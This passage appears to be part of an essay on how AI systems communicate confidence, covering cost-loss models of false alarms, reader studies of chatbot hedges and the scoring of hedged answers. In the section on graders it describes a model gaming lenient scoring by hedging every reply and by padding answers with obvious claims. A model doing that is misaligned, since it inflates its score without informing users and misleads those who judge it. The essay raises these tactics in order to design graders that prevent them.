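Warnings can lose their effect if most of them are false alarms. Roulston and Smith added this problem to the cost-loss model in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (2004). They estimate that answering the shepherd boy's cry cost the villagers $60 in lost work, while a wolf would eat $600 worth of sheep. The cost-loss ratio was 0.1, so the boy should have cried wolf whenever the chance of a wolf exceeded 10%. Most of his warnings could then have been false alarms even if he judged every probability correctly.

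In the simplest version of the model, the probability that villagers respond equals the boy's warning threshold. If he warns at 10%, they come 10% of the time, and if he warns only when certain, they always come. Suppose that his estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The average expense, in units of L, is then:

½ + *wr*(1 − *w*) − ½*w*(1 − *w*²)

Here *w* is the warning threshold and *r* is the cost-loss ratio. The first term is the loss if nobody responds, the second is the cost of responding, and the third is the loss that responding prevents. For the villagers, the best threshold is 59%, nearly six times their cost-loss ratio. This threshold reduces their average expense from 0.46 to 0.33, but the expense would be only 0.095 if they always heeded a 10% warning.

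As protection becomes very cheap, the best threshold approaches 58%. Roulston and Smith note that this is close to the 60% threshold the UK Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. If villagers are more tolerant of false alarms, the best threshold can be lower, around 30% in one case with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01.

These results come from assumed behavior rather than data, but the same problem applies to AI. If a system warned a clinician about every answer with more than a 2% chance of being wrong, it would flag answers that were 95% likely to be right, and 19 out of 20 of those warnings would be false alarms. She might soon stop reading them. Raising the threshold would keep her attention but leave some dangerous answers unmarked. Roulston and Smith therefore recommend issuing probabilities, which don't require the forecaster to guess how users will react to false alarms.

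Experiments partly support this recommendation. Bolton and Katok found that false alarms made students less willing to depart from their usual action even when they saw probabilities, though the effect was stronger when they saw only advice. Explaining to students how the advice worked was a poor substitute for showing them the probabilities.

LeClerc tested both remedies on 388 students, with a penalty of $5,000 and a cost-loss ratio of 0.2. Raising the advice threshold from 20% to 30% changed the expected expense from $1,050 to $1,033 per night, a difference that could easily be chance. This was a weak test of a higher threshold, because it reduced the share of false alarms only from 64% to 60%. Keeping the threshold at 20% and adding the probability reduced the expense to $991. That saved $9 compared with salting every night, while perfect use of the forecasts would have saved $80.

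### What readers infer from a chatbot's wording

People usually have to judge a chatbot's confidence from its prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well they do this. The researchers showed 301 people questions with explanations by one of three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the models' accuracy and with confidence calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to words.

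Readers generally overestimated the accuracy of the ordinary explanations. They also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

The choice of questions may exaggerate the overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and accuracy on the selected sets was only 50% to 63%. Someone used to a more accurate chatbot would reasonably have expected higher accuracy. But the choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length.

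In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that began by expressing low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. So the problem was at least partly that the ordinary explanations left out doubts the researchers could measure.

Rewording a hedge can't correct a bad confidence estimate. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models were still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A reader who also trusts the model too much will be most misled on hard questions, where she has the greatest need for a warning.

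### Scoring "probably"

*U-Lens* (2026) suggests that verbal hedges may be intuitive because people already use language to express doubt in conversation. But readers disagree about what the words mean. LeClerc cites a study in which "probable" could mean anything from about 50% to 95%, and "possible" almost anything. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), by contrast, lists "possible" among the phrases that people read consistently enough for a standard scale, along with "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". But it also reports that people interpret negative phrases such as "unlikely" less precisely.

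To score a phrase, we can ask a sample of readers what probability it conveys and treat their answers as the system's stated confidence. Suppose their readings of "probably" are spread evenly from 50% to 95%, and a model says "probably 300 milligrams" when the answer has a 70% chance of being right. The novelist's threshold is 40%, so she relies on the answer under any of these readings and saves 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 of L on average. The student's threshold is 80%. A third of readers take "probably" to mean more than that, and a student who reads it that way relies on the answer and loses 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 of L on average. Across all students, the average loss is 0.033 of L.

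If the model had given "70%" instead of the vague word, the novelist would have saved the same amount and the student would have lost nothing. The student would have lost more from the vague word if the answer had been 90% likely to be right. Two thirds of students would then have looked it up needlessly, and the average saving would have been 0.033, compared with 0.1 if the model had given a number.

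When users' thresholds are evenly spread, the harm from vagueness is easy to calculate with the Brier score. The average penalty for a phrase is the penalty for its mean reading plus the variance of the readings. In the example, the mean is 72.5% and the variance is 0.017, so vagueness adds 0.017 to the penalty whether the answer is right or wrong. A score that uses only the mean misses this difference, so it rates a phrase that readers interpret in many ways as highly as one they all read the same way, provided the means are equal.

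Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried two ways of giving each phrase a single number. One used a survey of 123 people, and the other used how often a model was right when it used the phrase on separate test questions. For GPT-4, switching from the survey to the measured accuracy reduced the calibration error from 0.148 to 0.028 on science questions and from 0.241 to 0.082 on questions about common misconceptions, but made almost no difference on trivia.

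The measured shares show what someone who has studied the model's record can learn from the phrases. Most readers haven't studied it, so the survey gives a better estimate of how useful the phrases are to them. The gap between the two scores shows how much a developer could gain by changing the model's wording or adding a number.

Asking another language model to interpret the phrases would be cheaper than a survey, but *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* reports that a model's interpretation of a phrase depends on whether it already judges the statement to be true. This bias is much larger in models than in people. A grader that judged the dose to be wrong might therefore interpret "probably" differently from an ordinary reader.

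### Graders and blanket hedges

Most leaderboards give no credit for doubt, so these questions don't come up in their scoring. Even when graders have a third category for abstentions, as in the SimpleQA results discussed earlier, they have to mark a hedged answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

A grader can treat a hedged answer as a plain answer or as an abstention, but neither choice gives the right score for every user. Suppose an answer is stated with a calibrated confidence of 70%. Treating it as a plain answer gives the right score for the novelist, who relies on it. At the student's error penalty of 4, however, it would score 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 on average, although he would look the answer up and lose nothing. Treating it as an abstention gives the right score for the student but leaves out what the novelist gains. AA-Omniscience's grader tends toward the first choice and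 AbstentionBench's toward the second.

A more lenient grader might accept hedged answers when they are right and not penalize them when they are wrong. A model could then avoid every penalty by starting each reply with "I'm not sure, but". Users can't tell from this *blanket hedging* which answers to check.

In the earlier example with 100 questions, the system's answers were right 72.5% of the time. If it attached a confidence of 72.5% to every answer, a user who already knew its accuracy would learn nothing more. The correctness-plus-Brier reward would average 0.526, compared with 0.606 if the system stated its confidences of 95%, 70% and 20%. The difference, 0.081, is the variance of those confidences. The same holds for any calibrated system, because its average reward is the average of *p*², while the reward for stating the average *p* on every answer is the square of that average. A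 hedge that never varies has zero variance, so it gets none of this extra reward.

A general warning can still help someone who thinks a chatbot is always right, but only until she learns otherwise. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) observe in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that such warnings appear on all the major platforms and that people often accept wrong answers anyway. Blanket hedges may do harm if they teach people to ignore the useful ones.

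### When an abstention is safer

If some readers ignore doubts, whether a system should hedge or abstain depends on who those readers are. Suppose again that a dose has an 80% chance of being right, and that looking it up costs the novelist and the clinician the same amount, C. The hedged answer saves the novelist 0.67C on average compared with an abstention. A clinician who heeds the hedge looks the dose up, as she would after an abstention. A clinician who ignores it saves C but has a 20% chance of losing 50C, so she is 9C worse off on average.

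If users include equal numbers of clinicians and novelists, abstaining is better overall when more than 7% of the clinicians ignore the hedge. If there are ten novelists for every clinician, abstaining is better only when more than 74% of the clinicians ignore it. The case for abstaining is therefore much stronger in a hospital's drug reference than in an app for writers.

None of these studies measured how often clinicians ignore hedges. In LeClerc's first experiment, students who saw probabilities or frequencies failed to salt on 23% of the nights when they should have, mostly because they took the risk when the chance of freezing was only slightly above 17%. A clinician knows far more about doses than the students knew about road salt. But if she also starts worrying at around 30%, as many of the students did, she will accept an answer with a 20% chance of error, which is ten times the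 chance she should accept.

The best reply to this argument is that developers can improve the hedge. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but...". LeClerc cites evidence that people understand climate risks better when a phrase comes with a number, as in "likely (70%)". A system could also add advice, such as "80% sure, so check before prescribing".

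Adding advice to a probability doesn't reliably stop people from gambling, however. In another of LeClerc's experiments, students who got both had an expected expense of $1,034 per night, compared with $1,121 for those who saw only the temperature. But when the chance of freezing was just above the threshold, they failed to salt 60% of the time, about as often as the others. The combination helped mainly by preventing unnecessary salting. For a user with a great deal to lose, unnecessary precautions matter less than missed ones, so an abstention may still be safer for her than even a well-designed hedge.

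### Answers with many claims

A longer reply can be partly right, but the theory of Kalai and colleagues counts it as an error if it contains any falsehood. A reply that makes ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, has about a 60% chance of containing no error. This probability is the relevant one for instructions in which one wrong step ruins the result, but it is less useful to someone who wants only one of the ten facts.

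Separate confidences let a user check only the doubtful parts of an answer. Suppose a reply gives the student five facts for his revision cards, four of them 99% likely to be right and one 60%. Each error is a loss of L, and each lookup has a cost of 0.2L. If he sees only an overall confidence, he does better to rely on all five facts than to look them all up, and his expected loss is 0.44L. If he sees a confidence for each fact, he can look up the doubtful one for 0.2L and rely on the rest at an expected loss of 0.04L, for a total of 0.24L.

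Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether such detail helps people. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words. Everyone could search the web or follow links to check the answers.

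The most detailed display made people agree with the model more often. The step scores didn't increase agreement, but people who saw them did less of their own checking. Both the overall score and the step scores made people less confident in their own answers. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The confidences displayed in the study may have been poor, so its results don't show that separate confidences are useless. The researchers deliberately kept the models' usual overconfidence, and the shading showed the probability of each exact word, which can be low even when the model's confidence in the fact is high. But the drop in checking is still a concern, since people seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for looking things up.

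If each claim is scored separately and every true claim earns points, a model can raise its score by adding obvious ones, such as that a child's dose may depend on body weight. Test designers can prevent this by listing in advance the facts the user needs. The grader then scores the confidence the reply conveys in each fact, treats missing facts as abstentions and gives no credit for extra ones. False extra claims should still lose points, because a reader may rely on them too.
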